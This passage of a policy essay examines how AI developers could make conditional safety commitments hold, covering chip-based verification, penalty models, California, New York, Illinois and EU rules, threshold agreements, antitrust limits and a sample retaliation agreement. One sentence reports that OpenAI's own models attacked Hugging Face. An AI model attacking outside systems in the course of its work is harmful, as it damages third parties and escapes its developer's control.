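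Irving's plan doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. The company that stopped still has to decide whether the others have followed before it starts training again, and it will be losing money while it decides. If a rival announces a six-week delay, for example, it may be unclear whether that counts. But this company is already holding back when the uncertainty arises, whereas a company with a conditional promise is still racing, and the uncertainty gives it a reason to continue.

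Mowshowitz agreed with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that many of the ways things could go well involve careful companies doing their best without one. He called this Alexander's strongest point. But he rejected the idea that urging companies to stop ruins the fallback. He thought extreme versions of SURA might ruin it, while reasonable ones would probably help it too, though he wasn't sure. He also put the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that a company that thinks its product might kill everyone needs a very good reason to keep building it.

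Anthropic's delay in November is the closest any developer has come to testing Irving's proposal. The company moved before its rivals and chose the terms itself. But Irving wants the length of the pause to depend on whether others join, whereas Anthropic's depends on when the company is satisfied with its own security and alignment work. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could slow down in response, but they don't know whether that would make Anthropic wait longer.

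## What makes a conditional commitment harder to abandon

A developer may abandon a conditional safety commitment because it can't see what its rivals are doing, breaking the commitment has few consequences, it can rewrite the terms, it would be holding back alone, or there is no agreement on when retaliation should end. Treaties, laws and contracts include measures against each of these problems, but every measure has gaps that another has to fill.

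### Checking what a rival does

Verification makes developers less likely to abandon a commitment out of fear that a rival will do so first, and it shortens the time a rival can cheat before anyone responds. Inspectors can read documents and interview staff, as outside assessors have begun to do at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they depend on what the company shows them. Hardware could supply evidence that a company can't easily alter.

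Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose pairing each AI chip with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed. An international body would oversee the factories, track the chips and test a random sample of finished devices. If it tests 1 in 1,000 devices, it has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. By the same formula, the chance is less than 10 percent for 100 tampered devices and over 99.99 percent for 10,000. Sampling is therefore better suited to promises about large training runs, which need many chips, than to preventing model theft, which might take only one compromised device.

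The chips could either only report what they do or also block forbidden computations. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based only on reporting could collapse suddenly. Every country would still own a large stock of unrestricted chips, so all of them could switch to forbidden training at once.

Even so, Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably make the more stable agreement, because a country that discovers a violation can respond immediately. If the chips enforce the rules and one country finds a way around them, its rivals stay locked in while it builds a lead. In their model, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first defector wins otherwise, defecting doesn't pay when

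W × (1−c) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and c at 10 percent, restraint holds as long as p is below 74 percent. Fast detection should keep p close to 50 percent. But if a country values winning twice as much as restraint, the limit falls to 56 percent, which leaves little room for error. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most countries would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defecting more tempting than the model implies.

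Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than computing power, and that better algorithms make any hidden chips more dangerous. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing personally.) If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in about four years a secret cluster with 1 percent of the computing power that an agreement allows could train a model as capable as the largest one permitted today. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore restrain AI development less and less over time.

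### Penalties for breaking a promise

Detection deters a developer only if being caught has serious consequences. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams choose whether to promise safety, and only those that promise and then cheat face punishment.

In one model, two teams race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A careful team pays for precautions and moves one step per round, while a careless team pays nothing and, in the main examples, moves 1.5 steps. A careless winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Because two careless teams finish 1.5 times as fast, they do better than two careful ones if the chance of disaster is below 33 percent. Above 78 percent, careful teams prevail without outside intervention. Between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would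 be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads because careless teams win races.

Before the race, the teams can agree to take precautions. If either declines, neither faces punishment. If a team agrees and then cheats, the other team or an outside institution slows it down. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful teams agree, keep their word and punish cheats, but they skip precautions against a team that won't agree. This works well when punishment slows the cheat by a full step per round and the punisher by only 0.3. When it slows both teams equally, some cheats survive.

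Han and colleagues prefer punishing only teams that break a promise to be careful, because punishing all carelessness would slow development even where the risk is low. But their model includes only the teams' gains and losses. If a disaster could also kill members of the public, it is hard to justify exempting a company just because it never promised to be careful.

The model also assumes that cheating is always detected, and that successful strategies spread through a population of 100 as players copy one another, whereas there are only a handful of AI developers and they may race only once. The model's punishment is severe, cutting a cheat's speed by two-thirds. A government could do something similar by restricting a company's access to chips, but a modest fine would have much less effect. Perhaps most importantly, Anthropic withdrew its promise halfway through the race, which a team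 in the model can't do.

### Whether a developer may change its framework first

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. But the law lets a developer weaken its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

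A developer breaks the law if it releases a model that its framework requires it to hold back, but apparently not if it deletes the requirement the day before and explains the change within the time allowed. The law does ban materially misleading statements about compliance, so leaving the old text online while following the new one would be risky.

The duty also covers only the document a developer designates as its framework, so OpenAI probably wouldn't violate it by breaking a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework. And the maximum fine is far smaller than the hundreds of millions of dollars a long delay could cost.

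California is stricter about comparisons with rivals. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't argue that a danger falls outside the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. It can still consider rivals when setting its own thresholds.

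New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same duty to comply and the same 30-day rule, but raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets a new state office write further reporting rules.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to assess whether they comply with the law's requirements for frameworks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must get access to all necessary materials. This should make it harder for a company to neglect its framework quietly. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as largely modelled on the other two laws, so a developer can probably still amend its framework before an audit.

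All three laws may also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) cites an executive order directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

The EU's rules make weakening a safety framework harder to defend. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company that changes its framework to send regulators the unredacted new version within five business days, and that version must still be "state-of-the-art". The company must also regularly assess whether it has followed its framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them. Even if it deletes a specific promise, the code still requires it to proceed only when the risks are acceptable, though the company itself decides what counts as acceptable.

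Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The European Commission's code makes one clear allowance for rivals' systems. A company doesn't have to follow the code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a model could be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. The code has no comparable exemption for other safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping with weapons.

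Unlike a voluntary promise, a law can bind a developer's rivals too, which may be one reason a company would ask for more regulation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models a month earlier had not triggered any disclosure rule.

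### Agreements that wait for enough members

Where no law binds everyone, developers can make an agreement that takes effect only once enough of them have joined, so that nobody has to hold back alone. In the stag hunt from earlier, A needed to be at least two-thirds confident in B before holding back. Suppose A instead signs an agreement that starts only if B signs too. A gets 4 if B signs and 2 if B doesn't, while A gets 2 either way if it refuses to sign. A can therefore sign no matter how unlikely it thinks B is to join, as long as it expects B to keep the agreement once it starts.

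American states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together have at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Until then, they keep their existing rules, so Maryland has given up nothing by joining first, in 2007.

The compact also limits when a state can leave. If a state withdraws in the last six months of a president's term, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until a president has qualified for the next term, so a state can't back out when it sees that a candidate it opposes is about to win. An AI agreement could have a similar notice period, so that no developer could leave just as a lead became most valuable.

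The main weakness of a threshold agreement is that it may never take effect. By April 2024, members of the compact had 209 electoral votes, 77 percent of what they needed, so it was still not in force. The members mostly lean Democratic, and Republican-leaning states have seen little reason to join. AI developers would face the same problem. If an agreement required members to control 80 percent of the computing power used to train leading models, any developer with more than 20 percent could block it by staying out. A lower threshold would be easier to reach, but it would let the agreement start while a stronger rival remained unrestrained.

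A joint promise to delay new models could also look like a violation of US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Safety may not be a good enough defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

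A shared standard for safety tests would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared limit on the speed of AI development. Companies can also lobby together for a law, ask the Justice Department how it views a planned agreement, or ask Congress for an exemption.

### Retaliation with a limit

An agreement also needs a way to respond to violations without setting off unconditional escalation. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for the Cold War that he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to match it. If the other side does, the next concession can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance, then goes back to offering concessions. The first side never gives up so much at once that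 it can't defend itself.

Two episodes suggest that announcing restraint first can lead a rival to reciprocate. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either, and the two superpowers and Britain signed the test ban treaty eight weeks later. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But the two sides already had strong reasons to cooperate, after the Cuban missile crisis in the first case and during the collapse of the Soviet Union in the second. The 1991 promises also did not provide for inspections, and the United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping them.

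AI developers should choose their form of retaliation carefully. If developer B weakens its safeguards against biological weapons and developer A does the same, A mainly endangers the public and may not hurt B at all. A would do better to keep its safeguards and recover lost ground in other ways, such as by resuming some of the training it had paused. A should also avoid steps it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Even extra training is only partly reversible, because A keeps what it learned.

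### A sample commitment

Suppose A and B each promise not to exceed a set amount of computing power in any training run until outside reviewers approve their safeguards. If antitrust law allows it, they could add these terms, which apply equally to both but appear here from A's side:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Condition | The judges find that B exceeded the limit, or B refuses an inspection for 14 days. A forecast or rumour isn't enough. |
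| Judge | Three inspectors with access to both companies' computing records. Each company chooses one, and those two choose the third. They rule within 14 days. |
| Response | A may exceed the limit by as much as B did, or by 25 percent if B refused an inspection. A keeps all its safeguards against misuse and theft. |
| Time limit | The response lasts as many days as B's violation did. The judges can renew it for 30 days at a time while B is still over the limit. |
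| Route back | B returns to the limit at once, and A does so when its time is up. A's response doesn't count as a violation. B can end it early by deleting the model it trained. |
| Changes | Either company must give six months' notice to change or leave the agreement, and can't do so during a dispute. |

A false alarm could arise when B releases a surprisingly strong model and A suspects that B exceeded the limit. If the inspectors check B's records and find that it used better algorithms, A has only had to hold back for up to two more weeks. If they wrongly find a 30-day violation, A gets 30 days above the limit and then both companies return to it. B has no right to retaliate, so the mistake doesn't start a cycle of retaliation, as it would under tit-for-tat. With four false alarms a year and a wrong ruling in 1 out of 20, the companies would lose an average of six days of mutual restraint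 a year.

Now suppose B really does cheat. The inspectors notice after 60 days and rule 14 days later, so A may then exceed the limit for 74 days while B returns to it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, counted per day, B gains 2 a day while it cheats and loses 3 a day during A's response. B therefore doesn't gain on average from cheating if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the inspectors will catch it and the race will still be going when they do. If the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each month, it has a 77 percent chance of lasting 74 days, so the inspectors would have to catch 86 percent of such violations. If they noticed violations within a week, they would need to catch only 72 percent.

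B also has to prefer accepting the penalty to racing openly. During A's response, B gets 0 a day instead of the 1 it would get in an open race, but once mutual restraint resumes it gets 3. B comes out ahead if it expects the race to last at least another 111 days. If B thinks its 74-day lead has already decided the race, it won't return to restraint on these terms, and only a government could make it stop racing.

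The terms also don't restrain a third developer, C, that never signed. A and B could agree in advance how far to raise their limit if C exceeds it, as the naval powers did with gun sizes in 1936. But they would need reliable evidence of what C is doing, and C has no reason to let their inspectors in unless a law requires it.
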